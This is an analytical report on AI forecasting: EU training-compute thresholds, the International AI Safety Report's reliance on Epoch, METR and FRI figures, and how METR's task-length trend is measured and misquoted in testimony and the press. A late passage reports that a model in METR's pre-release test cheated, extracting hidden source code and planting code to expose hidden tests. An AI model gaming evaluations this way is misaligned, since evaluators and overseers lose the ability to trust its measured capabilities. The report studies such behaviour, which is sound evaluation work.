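The Commission also differed from Heim and his co-authors on several other points. They wanted every developer to report both a hardware and a parameter estimate, and to use the geometric mean of the two to decide whether a model is over the threshold. The Commission accepts either estimate. They also wanted to exclude the compute used to generate most synthetic data, meaning text that other models generate for training, because a developer can reuse it for many models. The Commission counts this compute unless the data is public. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

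The two also differ on models built from other models. Suppose a company combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. The experts would have counted only the largest model's compute, for a total of 10^25. Under the guidelines, the company has to add up the compute behind all the weights it combined, which gives 10^26. The Commission is more lenient about distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The small model's developer does not have to count the compute used to train the large one.

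### Checking what companies report

Heim and his co-authors list several ways to detect companies that underreport their compute or don't report it at all, some of which require little more than the documents companies already have to keep. Officials could compare the two estimates, with a discrepancy of more than tenfold treated as evidence of non-compliance. They could also make a third estimate from the electricity the run consumed, or look for models that perform much better than their reported compute would suggest. This last check applies Epoch's benchmark method to enforcement.

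These checks are better at catching mistakes than fraud. A company that understated its tokens and its chip-hours by the same factor would produce matching figures. To rule this out, officials need information from someone other than the developer. Cloud companies could supply it, but about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would depend on other governments or on voluntary cooperation. Some developers also own their data centers or are closely tied to a cloud company.

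Undeclared training runs are even harder to find. The study suggests mapping large computing clusters and their owners using public reports, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images. Epoch already maps data centers this way. The study also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers. I suspect these would uncover more runs than satellite images would, since many employees at a company know roughly how large its training runs are.

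### How many models are above the thresholds?

In spring 2026, secondary websites gave figures for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP that ranged from 12 to over 30. The figure of 12 may be a count of companies, since the 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers. The list ends in mid-2025 and covers models worldwide, including any not offered in the EU. It leaves out fine-tuned versions of models already on it. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models were also above the threshold.

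Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 30, 2025) projects how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute. It starts from spending on the largest training run, extrapolates the growth in the number of models, and distributes compute among them according to the historical pattern. It covers only "notable" models, which Epoch selects for features such as citations, cost or state-of-the-art results, and it counts each new training run once.

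| Threshold | Number of models | What Epoch counted | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 201, perhaps 126 more | Models it had identified | July 2025 |
| 10^25 | 33, perhaps 22 more | Publicly disclosed models, without separate fine-tunes | Mid-2025 |
| 10^26 | About 30 (10 to 80) | Projection, notable models only | Start of 2027 |
| 10^26 | Over 200 (61 to 528) | Projection, notable models only | 2030 |

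The ranges in brackets come from a scenario in which investment levels off and another in which it booms. Only two models on the mid-2025 list had estimates above 10^26. The estimate for xAI's Grok-3 was 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but thought it could have used as little as 5 × 10^25.

Heim and his co-authors used Epoch's data to project the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026. Their uncertainty range runs from 25 to 2,007 models. That is too wide for an office to plan its staff around, and the lower end was already below the number on Epoch's list.

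### Raising the threshold

The compute study concludes that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. It recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year so that it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If Epoch's median projection holds, about 30 models will have passed 10^26 by the start of 2027, so the new threshold would soon need raising too.

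They also discuss a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. In mid-2025, when that run was Grok-3, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But companies could not plan around a moving threshold, and a leading developer could shift it by choosing when to disclose a large run.

The European Commission had still not committed to an update in April 2026, and at the start of May its page for the guidelines offered only the July 2025 text. However, the Commission can relieve individual developers without changing the threshold. It wrote in the guidelines that "high-impact capabilities" are not a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving, and that it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold when a developer contests its classification. A developer that makes the case could therefore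 get an exemption for a model that is slightly above 10^25 and well behind the best.

### Where compute stops tracking ability

Everything so far assumes that training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. This assumption holds best for pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns to predict text. Developers get a growing share of a model's ability from later training, which can use very little compute. Heim and his co-authors estimate that one fine-tuning stage for Llama 3.1 405B used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. In another case they cite, researchers raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute.

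The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that taught it to reason step by step. This is a problem for the one-third rule, because that 20% equals only a quarter of the compute used before it. A company that did the same to somebody else's model would stay below a third and would not become the provider of a new model.

Extra compute for inference, for example to try several answers and pick the best, can also make up for a smaller training run. It counts toward the EU threshold only if it is used during training. Heim and his co-authors think this is right for a rule aimed at developers, because the people who deploy a model decide how much compute to use on each answer.

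Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train the older GPT-4.5. The comparison is uncertain because Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, comes from benchmark scores. If the comparison is right, a rule that used compute to identify the most advanced models would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, though the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP may still cover both.

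The compute study warned that compute thresholds would stop working as a way to prevent harm if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them through later training that used little compute. It reported no sign of this yet. It also said that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models appeared.

Reasoning models also make outside estimates harder. Epoch doesn't apply its benchmark method to them because extra computing during use raises their scores, which would make their training runs look larger than they were. It therefore lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without an estimate. The study suggests that officials look for suspiciously strong models, but they would have the same difficulty.

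## What part do forecasting groups play in the International AI Safety Report?

Forecasting groups supply most of the numbers on future AI progress in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the scientific evidence on the most capable AI systems and their risks. Governments asked for the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The first edition came out in January 2025, and the second and latest came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report.

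The UK government commissioned the report, and UK AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide its secretariat. A press release for the report describes the role of the secretariat at UK AISI as operational support. UK AISI has also paid Epoch AI for consultations and is a partner of METR, and both groups are among the report's main sources.

An Expert Advisory Panel advises Bengio on the report's content. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member, according to a short summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United States is not among the 29, although all four forecasting groups and most of the leading AI developers are based there. In the report itself, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the panel gave only technical feedback and that neither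 the panel nor the report endorses any policy. The writers had full discretion over the text. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, senior advisers, civil society organizations and companies commented on a combined draft. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models METR tests.

### Who took part

The 2026 edition's writing team has 34 members, counting Bengio, and one of them, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, comes from a forecasting group. Ho also helped write the 2025 edition, as did Tamay Besiroglu, who has co-written several Epoch studies. Philip Fox, whose report on German computing strategy relied heavily on Epoch's data, was one of the 2026 edition's four core writers. No writer lists an affiliation with METR or FRI, though the report draws on work by both. The informal reviewers included Jaime Sevilla of Epoch, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures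 Project, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who has also co-written work with Epoch.

Ho led a 2024 study of how quickly AI algorithms become more efficient and co-wrote Epoch's comparison of the compute used for GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. The International AI Safety Report cites both in its section on capabilities by 2030. Its list of contributors doesn't show who drafted which section, so an outsider can't tell whether Ho was summarizing his own research.

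Skeptics of fast AI progress also took part. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University helped write both editions, and his colleague Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser to the second. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that organizations and regulators need years to adapt to AI, however fast the technology improves. Bengio and colleagues contrast this argument with evidence that some sectors have adopted AI tools quickly, and they do not resolve the disagreement.

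Some of the skeptical evidence comes from the forecasting groups themselves. METR ran the study in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex coding tasks when they used AI, although they believed it was speeding them up. The report's sources for doubting that AI could rapidly accelerate its own development include an Epoch article by Ege Erdil, *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines* (2025). The 2030 section therefore does not rely only on the work of people who expect fast progress.

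### The figures for 2030

The section on capabilities by 2030 adds 89 sources to the report's reference list, and Epoch AI published 17 of them. Epoch AI researchers also co-wrote others, including Ho's efficiency study. The table lists the section's main figures and charts that are based on the three groups' work, with Bengio and colleagues' caveats.

| Figure or chart | Source | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
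| Chart of training compute, 2012–2025, with the largest runs now above 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI | "Likely" |
| Training compute grows about 5 times a year, or roughly 3,000 times by 2030 | Epoch AI | Only if the trend continues |
| Chips and energy allow this growth until about 2030 | Epoch AI | Only if investors keep paying |
| Algorithms need 2–6 times less compute each year for the same result | Epoch AI researchers and co-authors | Limited data; experts disagree about how long this can last |
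| Training datasets grow 2.5 times a year | Epoch AI researchers and co-authors | High-quality text is finite |
| The largest training runs cost about $500 million, and the next generation $1–10 billion | Epoch AI | Returns are uncertain |
| Chart of AI companies' annualized revenue | Epoch AI | Estimates |
| The largest training runs will need 4–16 gigawatts in 2030 | Epoch AI and co-authors | Only at current growth rates |
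| GPT-5 solves about 25% of FrontierMath problems | Epoch AI | Depends on extra compute during use |
| Chart of the software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, whose length doubles every seven months | METR | Tasks are tidier than real work |
| AI beats people at two-hour AI research tasks but not at eight-hour ones | METR | Omits real-world bottlenecks |
| Chance that AI progress speeds up threefold: 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | METR | Pilot study |
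| Even chance that AI solves 55% of FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | FRI | Gains may not extend beyond mathematics and programming |
| AI uses 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030 | FRI | Median forecast |
| Self-driving vehicles are still limited in 2030 | FRI | Depends on infrastructure, regulation and culture |

The section's caveats are mostly good, and a careful reader could use it without being misled about the overall picture. However, it gives two figures for growth in the compute used to train the largest models and does not explain the difference. In the summary box at the top, Bengio and colleagues write that this compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits. A few pages later, the figure for continued growth is roughly 3,000-fold. The first looks like three years of fivefold growth (5^3 = 125) and the second like five (5^5 = 3,125). One of the sources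 for the growth rate, an Epoch study by Sevilla and a colleague, estimates 4–5 times a year. At four times a year, five years of growth comes to about 1,000-fold.

A technical supplement to the section gives a third figure for training compute in 2030, 10,000 times GPT-4's. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that Grok-3, the largest run on its mid-2025 list, used 4.6 × 10^26. Based on those estimates, the three figures imply training runs in 2030 of about 6 × 10^28, 2 × 10^29 and 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP. The highest is 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same trend and appear within a few pages.

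I think the passage on algorithms also contains an error. Bengio and colleagues write that if efficiency keeps improving at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match a given ability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. The upper end is sixfold a year, which compounds to about 1,300-fold over four years (6^4). The lower and middle estimates, twofold and threefold a year, would give roughly the 10 to 100 range (2^4 is 16 and 3^4 is 81).

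This matters for the compute thresholds in American and European law. After a 100-fold improvement, a developer would need 10^24 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^26. After a 1,300-fold improvement, it would need less than 10^23, which is below even the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. Few people expect sixfold gains to last that long, but an official who wants to plan for the worst case should use the 1,300-fold figure.

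Bengio and colleagues also note that during 2025 a growing share of capability gains came from later stages of training and from inference. Even if Epoch's trend correctly predicts the size of future training runs, it may therefore be a weaker guide than it once was to what the models will be able to do.

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside industry sources, meaning papers that an AI company published or that have more than half their authors at one. Sources from Epoch, METR and FRI have no asterisks. The definition doesn't cover funding, so a nonprofit's study would go unmarked even if an AI company had paid for it, as Google DeepMind did for Epoch's *AI in 2030*.

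### The half-hour task

The 2026 International AI Safety Report has a page near the front on developments since the first edition. On that page, Bengio and colleagues write that coding agents can now "reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The figure comes from METR's time horizon measurements.

"Reliably" here means an 80% success rate, a figure that appears only in later sections. Most people wouldn't describe a programmer who failed at one task in five as reliable. If an agent attempted five such tasks and its failures were independent, it would complete all five only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

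In the International AI Safety Report's section on 2030, Bengio and colleagues write that an 80% success rate probably falls below what many professional settings would require for unsupervised work. In the section on current abilities, they call the reliable automation of long or complex tasks infeasible for now. They also report there that agents can handle tasks of just over two hours at a 50% success rate, compared with half an hour at 80% on the same tests. The sentence on the front page gives the half-hour figure without the success rate, so anyone who copies it will leave the rate out.

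The half-hour figure also went out of date quickly. By May 2026, METR's best value at 80% was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about six times as long. At the report's seven-month doubling time, that increase would take about 18 months. The "just over two hours" figure matches METR's original result of 138 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Counting from then, the trend would have reached three hours in early 2027, around nine months after METR's figure did.

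Some of this increase came from METR's change of tasks and software in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's figure at 50% by more than half. If the 80% figures rose by a similar proportion, the change accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the sixfold increase, and the rest is real improvement or noise. Bengio and colleagues had projected tasks of several hours by 2027, so they correctly expected an increase but underestimated its speed.

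The projection for 2030 also depends heavily on which part of the year is meant. If task length starts at half an hour in August 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 95 hours, or 12 working days, at the start of 2030 and nearly 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, by the end. Bengio and colleagues summarize this as tasks that would take engineers "multiple days", which is fair for the start of the year but much too low for the end.

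They had already recognized that a yearly report would struggle to keep up. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) announced the first of two Key Updates, short supplements to the 2025 edition. The first covered capabilities and their implications for risk. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. A single update in mid-2026 would have been enough to replace the half-hour figure.

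### What the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted

In the foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio lists new research by FRI and the OECD among the main changes since the first. The research was meant to give policymakers more specific forecasts and scenarios despite the uncertainty. Forecasts also make up a larger share of this edition because its scope is narrower than that of its predecessor, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

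The International AI Safety Report took its Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) forecasts from LEAP, the institute's expert survey. The most precise was about FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. The experts gave AI an even chance of solving 55% of the problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The best systems solved under 2% when Epoch released the test in 2024, and GPT-5 later solved about 25%.

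Bengio and colleagues describe these problems as undergraduate-level, but according to their technical supplement, about a quarter are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half require graduate-level knowledge, and the rest are research questions that could take a leading mathematician days. A policymaker who read only the main text would think the experts' predictions were about much easier problems.

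The FrontierMath forecast now looks far too low. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, an especially hard set of FrontierMath problems, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Such a model would almost certainly solve more than 75% of the easier problems, a level the median expert had expected in 2030. The comparison isn't exact because Epoch had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems that June, but the corrections can hardly explain a gap of about four years.

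A median forecast should turn out too low about half the time, so one miss proves little. But the panel's forecast for METR's time horizon also looks likely to be too low, since METR's best figure had almost reached the median year-end forecast before the May 2026 survey closed. The institute itself wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

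The panel's other forecasts aren't necessarily too low. Whether AI uses 7.4% of US electricity in 2030 depends on how fast companies can build data centers and power plants, and the spread of self-driving cars depends on regulators and the public. People who underestimate benchmark scores could easily overestimate both. Neither forecast can be checked until 2030.

The forecasts of AI speeding up AI research come from a separate METR pilot study, which asked forecasters how likely it was that two years of progress in the near future would match the progress made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% for AI forecasting experts and 8% for superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues add that estimates "increased to 18%" if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This can only refer to the superforecasters, since the experts were already at 20%. An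 official who applied the 18% to both groups would wrongly conclude that the experts thought such rapid progress was less likely if AI systems became that capable.

### The OECD's four scenarios

For the overall course of AI to 2030, Bengio and colleagues give no single forecast. They present four scenarios that Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues at the OECD developed in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026):

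1. **Progress stalls.** AI systems in 2030 quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up and need a lot of help. The historical comparison is the speed of passenger aircraft, which leveled off after 1960.
2. **Progress slows.** They are useful assistants that can work on a computer for the user, but can't learn new skills robustly. Antibiotic discovery slowed in a similar way after the 1960s.
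3. **Progress continues.** They are like expert collaborators and can do many professional tasks that might take a person a month. The comparison is Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips.
4. **Progress accelerates.** They match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and work like remote employees. The comparison is DNA sequencing, whose progress sped up when new methods arrived.

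The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and gives no probabilities. This avoids false precision, but it leaves a finance ministry with no guidance on whether to spend more time preparing for the first scenario or the fourth. The FRI forecasts could have helped, but the panel's questions in the report cover individual benchmarks and sectors, not which scenario is most likely.

The OECD's scenarios depend partly on the forecasting groups' work. The third relies on Epoch for evidence that compute can keep growing and on METR for evidence that abilities are growing rapidly. The second, in which bottlenecks slow progress, relies on the same Epoch study as the third, which is reasonable because the study examined both the limits to growth and the room for it. But a reader who sees Epoch's compute trend in one part of the section and the OECD's third scenario in another may count them as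 two pieces of evidence for continued progress, even though the scenario partly repeats Epoch's evidence.

Some AI systems already do work on the scale of the third scenario. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch in which agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. These tasks are unusually well defined, because the agent can compare its version with the original, and the third scenario involves much more, including dealing with other people and learning on the job. Still, these results make it harder to argue that AI in 2030 will look like the first scenario, unless the gains turn out to be confined to programming.

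### How governments used the report

The International AI Safety Report's 2026 edition came out shortly before the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. According to the press release, its findings would inform discussions there. In forewords to the report, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, wrote that the summit would showcase it, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote that the report was intended to help shape national strategies. Neither minister mentioned a forecast. Vaishnaw drew attention to safety commitments and to fair access to computing power and data for poorer countries.

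Hosting and promoting a report is weak evidence that it influenced policy, especially when the governments involved helped launch it. The forewords show that ministers were willing to put their names to the document. Showing that the forecasts affected a decision would require finding them in a national plan or the record of a negotiation.

Governments have since presented the report to their own publics. Australia's government, for example, nominated Liming Zhu of its science agency, CSIRO, to the advisory panel, and its Department of Industry has a page on the report, *International AI safety report 2026*, which it updated in June 2026. The page summarizes the main risks and the uncertainty about 2030, including the possibility that progress will slow or plateau. This is a cautious way to pass on the forecasting evidence, and it is hard to misquote. But an Australian official would not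 learn from the page that the range of outcomes for 2030 rests partly on the work of Epoch and METR.

Kenya, which also nominated a panel member, had a launch of the report at Daystar University. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, opens with the three categories of risk, then covers how many people use AI and the harm from faked images and voices. In places where fewer than one person in ten uses AI, these issues may well be more urgent than the length of the software tasks AI can complete.

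Governments now have a second international assessment to draw on. In July 2026, a UN scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. It covers more subjects than the *International AI Safety Report*, including human rights, culture and child safety, and Bengio and colleagues describe the two as complementary. One of the UN panel's seven subjects is the course of AI progress, so its members face the same choice of trend data as the Safety Report's writers. The data they choose will reach every UN member state, including the United States, which had no nominee on the advisory panel for the Safety Report's 2026 edition.

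## What does the task-length trend measure, and how do officials and witnesses quote it?

METR's task-length trend tracks the length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so, as METR notes on the chart's page, a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean an agent can work alone for two hours.

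Few measurements of AI are as widely known as METR's task-length chart. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Philip Fox calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition he helped write.

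### From timed people to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first published the paper as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and later added "Software" to the title, making it more accurate.

METR started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer can score every task. Each task also has to be a single piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

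METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that is less affected by one very slow person. On the two sets of longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Leaving out the failures may make hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who gave up might have needed the most time. METR had no timed attempts for 21 tasks and used researchers' estimates instead.

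AI agents attempted each task about eight times, and METR marked each run as a success or a failure. For each model it then fitted a curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. The curve depends on the ratio of the two lengths, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two.

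Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where steady doubling makes a straight line. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trust this growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because if the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long but the growth rate barely changes.

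An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks the agent always completes could safely hand them over, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

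### The gap between 50% and 80%

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it. On the original tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. The first figure is almost 11 times the second.

The two figures are enough to recover the whole curve. Setting p to 0.8 gives (27/289)^β = 1/4, so β is about 0.58. The formula then predicts success at any other length:

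| Length of task for a skilled person | Opus 4.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

Opus 4.5's success rate falls very slowly as tasks get longer. It would have needed to succeed on only seven percentage points more of the eight-hour tasks to become an "eight-hour" model, so a small gain in reliability can produce a headline about much longer tasks. The slow decline also means that the model fails on some short tasks, including one in ten at seven minutes.

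*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes a simpler model, in which an agent's chance of success halves with each fixed addition to a task's length. If that held for Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. METR's figure is 27 minutes, so the agent failed at many more short tasks than a constant half-life would predict.

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, with nearly the same doubling time, 204 days against 207. METR has used these results to answer critics who consider 50% too low a bar. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, and it says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Under the table's formula, Opus 4.5's 99% horizon is about seven seconds, which supports the second point.

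The first point looked weaker in late 2025. Between GPT-5 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon stayed at about half an hour. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, put the 50% horizon at about 14 and a half hours, roughly 14 times the 80% horizon of 63 minutes. The 80% horizon had risen to 3 hours 6 minutes by May, but for half a year an official's impression of AI progress would have depended on which measure they followed.

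### Doubling times and revisions

Each published doubling time covers a different set of models. The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each doubling time, to get from GPT-5's original 2 hours 17 minutes to eight hours.

| Doubling time | What it covers | From 2 h 17 min to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 12 months |
| 196 days | 2019 onward, tasks revised in January 2026 | 12 months |
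| 131 days | Models since 2023, revised tasks | 8 months |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, revised tasks | 5 months |
| 3.6 months | Recent models, as reported in November 2026 | 6.5 months |

METR's January 2026 revision made the trend steeper by raising the estimates for some newer models and lowering them for some older ones. GPT-5's estimate rose, Opus 4.5's went from 289 minutes to 320, and the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from nine minutes to four. The trend changed even though, as METR said, the new estimates generally fell within its earlier uncertainty ranges for individual models.

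In March, METR corrected an error in its regularization, which keeps a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12 and changed the estimates for earlier models less. Statistical choices like regularization affect the results more as models complete more of the tasks, because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the length at which it fails half the time. METR therefore calls figures above 16 hours from those tasks unreliable.

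Cheating also complicated METR's (2026) pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these runs. A government repeating the measurement would have to make similar judgments about cheating, and two careful teams could get very different numbers from the same model.

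METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

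That sentence gives no success rate. If it refers to METR's usual 50%, Astra's 80% horizon could be from about three hours, using Opus 4.6's ratio between the two horizons, to about ten, using the lowest ratio in the original paper. In METR's first long-range projection, Kwa and colleagues extended the trend since 2019 and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. A 40-hour horizon is about two doublings short of that. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, two doublings would end in 2027 at either 3.6 or seven months each. Kwa and colleagues had already noted that the faster growth since 2024 would put the date in 2027 or even late 2026.

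### Samuel Hammond's testimony

Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US technology-policy group, testified to a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee on September 17, 2025. According to the committee's transcript, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), he said METR had found that the length of tasks AI agents can perform "doubles roughly every four to seven months", and that the trend had held for six years. He added that GPT-5 could do tasks that take human engineers an average of two hours and 17 minutes, and that if the trend continued, agents would within two doublings, or eight to 14 months, be able to do tasks that take people a full eight-hour workday.

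He got a good deal right. He named METR and the model, quoted the current figure to the minute, explained that task length refers to human time, and made the forecast conditional on the trend continuing. He had five minutes to speak, which left little room for qualifications.

The most serious omission is the 50% success rate. A member of Congress would have understood that GPT-5 can do two-hour engineering tasks, but it failed every attempt at about a third of them. At an 80% success rate, its time horizon was about half an hour, which would have sounded much less striking to Congress.

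Hammond also combined two growth rates into one trend. Only the seven-month rate comes from six years of data. The four-month rate describes models since 2024, and Kwa and colleagues had written that they had low confidence in it because it rested on only seven models. The two rates can't both describe the whole period from GPT-2, which had a two-second horizon, to GPT-5, 78 months later. Doubling every seven months would have raised two seconds to about 75 minutes, fairly close to GPT-5's actual 2 hours 17 minutes, while doubling every four months would have raised it to more than 400 hours.

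The arithmetic in Hammond's forecast is roughly right. Going from 137 minutes to 480 (eight hours) is a 3.5-fold increase, or 1.8 doublings, which he rounded up to two. Two doublings would reach about nine hours, so the rounding made his forecast slightly cautious. Without it, his rates give seven to 13 months instead of eight to 14.

He also widened the scope, from tasks for "human engineers" in his first sentence to tasks that take "humans" a workday in his second. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it timed were new to each project, so the workday in the forecast is that of a new hire or a freelancer. In a small experiment on METR's own code, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer eight hours might take an experienced colleague between half an hour and an hour and a half.

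At the 50% success rate, the forecast came true early. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, five months after the hearing. Part of the gain came from the January revision, which had raised GPT-5's figure to 214 minutes, 1.2 doublings short of the forecast. At the 80% rate, the best figure was 3 hours 6 minutes in May, when his eight-to-14-month window opened.

Data on real work is even further from what the committee probably understood. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an update on its internal use of coding agents, OpenAI estimates that in October 2026, 13 months after the hearing, the agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. By that estimate, agents at a company that built some of the best ones still failed at most of these tasks, so they did not fit the ordinary meaning of "can autonomously perform" a day's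 work.

With its qualifiers, the claim would have taken about 40 words: GPT-5 completes about half of the self-contained software tasks that would take a skilled newcomer to the project two hours and 17 minutes. For leading models, that task length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. That version would have supported Hammond's first recommendation, that the government monitor the most advanced models in real time, just as well.

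Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, mentioned Elon Musk's prediction that the singularity could come in 2026. Hammond, who described the singularity as the point when AI systems can build their own successors, called that "pretty aggressive" and expected it within the decade. Minutes later, Representative John McGuire told Hammond that he, Hammond, had said 2026. If members can misattribute a date they heard in the same hearing, they have little chance of learning about a success rate that the witness never mentioned.

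### Versions that reach officials second-hand

The International AI Safety Report's statement about half-hour tasks kept more of METR's meaning than Hammond's account did, but both left out the success rate. Others who cite METR's figures have also left out parts of them, and an official who relies on these accounts will start from a wrong version.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes METR's data, says near the top that a model's score is "the longest task that the model can complete". This is wrong, because the horizon is a point on a fitted curve, and a model fails many shorter tasks and completes some longer ones. When o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, it succeeded at several tasks of over four hours. Epoch explains METR's method further down the page, but a busy reader may stop at the first description.

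*AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a report by the British radio station Coast FM, says AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months. The doubling is in the length of the tasks, and the table for Opus 4.5 shows how little extra skill a longer horizon can require. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, and Faisal both give the doubling time on the original plot as four months, when the original finding was seven. This mistake makes the 3.6 months in November's update look like a continuation of the old trend, although it is nearly twice as fast, so a minister briefed from these articles would miss the acceleration.

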